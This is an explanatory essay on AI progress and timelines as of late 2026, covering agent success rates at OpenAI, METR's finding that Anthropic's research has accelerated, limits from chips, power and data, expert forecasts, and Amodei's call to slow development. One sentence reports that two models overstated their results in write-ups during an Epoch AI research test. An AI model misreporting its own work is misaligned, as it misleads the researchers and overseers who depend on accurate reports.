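In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people at all. He ridiculed a claim circulating on social media that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks that take people over an hour. Figures from inside the AI companies now allow a rough check on claims like this.

### What the companies' own work shows

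OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If these tasks are typical, Marcus was right to doubt the claim about messy work, which had to come true by about spring 2026.

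Success rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves a finished model to users.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most careful case against the extrapolations, using OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. He finds that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and, even after he adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

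Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled programmers who don't know the project, and someone who works on it every day might be up to ten times as fast. A 27-hour task on METR's scale could then take an insider about three hours, and OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks. So results on the benchmark and on real work roughly agree at 50% success, but not at 80%. The disagreement at 80% suggests that agents still fail at many short, ordinary tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context that every employee has.

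Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. The projected dates depend more on this growth rate than on the starting point.

| Starting point in late 2026 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
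| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80% success) | 3.6 months | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80% success) | 7 months | Early 2032 | Spring 2034 |

Starting from 16 minutes instead of 27 hours delays the year-long task by only about two years at the fast rate. If the doubling time is also slower, the total delay is more than five years.

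OpenAI's success rates don't show which growth rate is right. In October its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeeded about a quarter of the time therefore doubled in less than seven months, faster than the slower rate in the table. But the length at which they succeed 80% of the time could still be growing more slowly, as Naam argues.

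All of this concerns software and AI research. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly related to programming and mathematics, but warned that AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR tried some tasks of this kind in November. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he wasn't surprised. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but nobody has shown that they are improving nearly as fast as the headline trend.

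### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The early dates depend largely on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors.

By then, METR had begun checking this at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks there, with access to internal test scores, information about training, and staff. Their report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though they consider that figure very uncertain.

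METR is confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in computing power from Anthropic buying more chips, an obvious alternative explanation. A burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for so long, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement).

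There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic's public record partly reflects the company catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

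Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would have given competitors a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a sound reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important number in the debate.

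Some of the more dramatic figures deserve little weight. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's own index gives a more modest picture, with Claude taking part in over 90% of the company's AI research and development work from August but leading only 26% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

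AI has done much less well in experiments where it has to do research alone. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

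In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

Neither test is large. Epoch AI also compared its models with a method already known to work. Most people who try to invent a training method fail, so a fairer comparison would include them. But the results are consistent with what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that progress comes mainly from people working with AI rather than from AI alone. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments faster, even if people still supply most of the good ideas.

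How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If people still choose what to try, and that takes a fifth of the total effort, research becomes at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. That would still be extraordinary, but an intelligence explosion would probably require AI to take over the last fifth as well, and models seem weakest at this kind of judgement.

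### Chips, electricity and data

Shortages could slow progress before AI gets that far. Computing power is the most discussed limit, but it now seems less restrictive than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He has also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations would probably not have affected them.

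Kaplan's evidence includes each model's loss after pretraining, the stage before any reinforcement learning. A Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives figures for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
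| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but reinforcement learning made o1 far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scored below o1 and o3. Developers can therefore make large gains without a bigger pretraining run. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says that a regulation limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not have covered the Hugging Face incident.

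Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a new design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If many real improvements are like this, better algorithms depend partly on growing supplies of chips, and AI researchers with a fixed supply would make slower progress than past trends suggest. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, when the scale of their training has hardly changed. He asks them to publish data that would show whether he is right.

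Electricity matters too, because more chips need more power. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) identified power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits, but estimated that by 2030 a company could probably do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. This assumes someone is willing to pay for it and build the power stations.

Data may be a harder limit for general ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, only 20 times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning gets around this shortage where a program can check the answers, because a model can then practise on new problems indefinitely. It can attempt a million programming exercises in a week. Reinforcement learning works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm. For example, it takes years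 to find out whether a new school curriculum worked.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, chips or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. Its researchers changed their minds several times during the investigation and say they aren't confident in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it.

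### The forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Forecasters often give dates for different events, so their disagreements can look larger or smaller than they are. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has moved his estimate closer over time. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested about 2030. In October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By AGI he usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, a demanding standard. He says continual learning and other problems still need solving.

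Amodei, using a slightly different standard, has said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, as quoted in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, which published the well-known scenario "AI 2027", focuses on when AI could fully automate AI research. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had come to expect this later than 2027, but after METR's report he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Provided nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if it hadn't nearly happened by the end of 2028.

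Surveys of researchers have given much later dates but have moved in the same direction.

| Source of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2060 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | The same | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
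| Amodei | AI surpasses almost all people at almost everything | Shortly after 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The researchers' estimate moved 13 years earlier in one year. These surveys predate reasoning models and useful agents, so they are now better evidence of how quickly expert opinion changes than of when AGI will arrive. They also asked about every task, including physical ones, which probably made the estimated dates later.

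The most alarming recent forecasts come from a small group. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks there is a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier and says that even most people who fear such disasters think the extreme risks are a few years away. The people in this group know one another well and often react to the same evidence, so if five of them change their minds after one METR report, that is much less informative than five independent forecasts.

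### Who has been right so far

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd calculates that they passed $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

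METR's staff had also expected less acceleration than they found at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, far below METR's central estimate of the overall acceleration.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AGI is decades away, but it doesn't show that the leaders' dates for AGI are only slightly early. Todd scored countable outcomes that could occur within 18 months, such as revenue and test results, and models improve fastest where results are easy to count. "AI 2027" correctly predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and METR's estimate is even several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

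Dates for AGI itself have a worse history: even I. J. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Company leaders' proposals also show what they expect. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. He didn't propose halting training or technical progress. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that even one or two extra years before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that he thought those levels were close.

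His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

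Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the call on the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Three rivals who rarely agree thus endorsed the idea that AI was moving too fast. However, a company risks very little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else, so their support is better evidence of what they want the public to believe than of what they privately expect.

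In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He also asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. His reason was that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

Critics see this as marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's shares had started trading eleven days before the second essay, and that they rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Part of that rise may have come from funds that track certain share indexes, which had to buy the stock that day. A stronger objection is that nobody outside the company can check the delay. Anthropic chose the original date, decides when the safety work is good enough, and had already told investors in October about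 a delay of more than a month.

Leaders do have reasons to exaggerate. A company that seems close to AGI finds it easier to raise money and hire people, and a slowdown that applies to every company protects whichever is ahead. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage. Hassabis has admitted choosing some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and economists.

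But calling a product dangerous is an odd way to sell it, because it invites regulation. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and let competitors gain on it. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this true of only some decisions.

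A company with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, and the best test is whether people who own no shares in it reach the same view from the same data. METR's researchers did, at least about the recent acceleration, and several of them had expected to find less. They aren't fully independent, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the data and Anthropic decides what METR may publish. OpenAI's figures for its own agents are a better example of how to settle the question, because they are public enough for a sceptic like Naam to use against the industry's forecasts.
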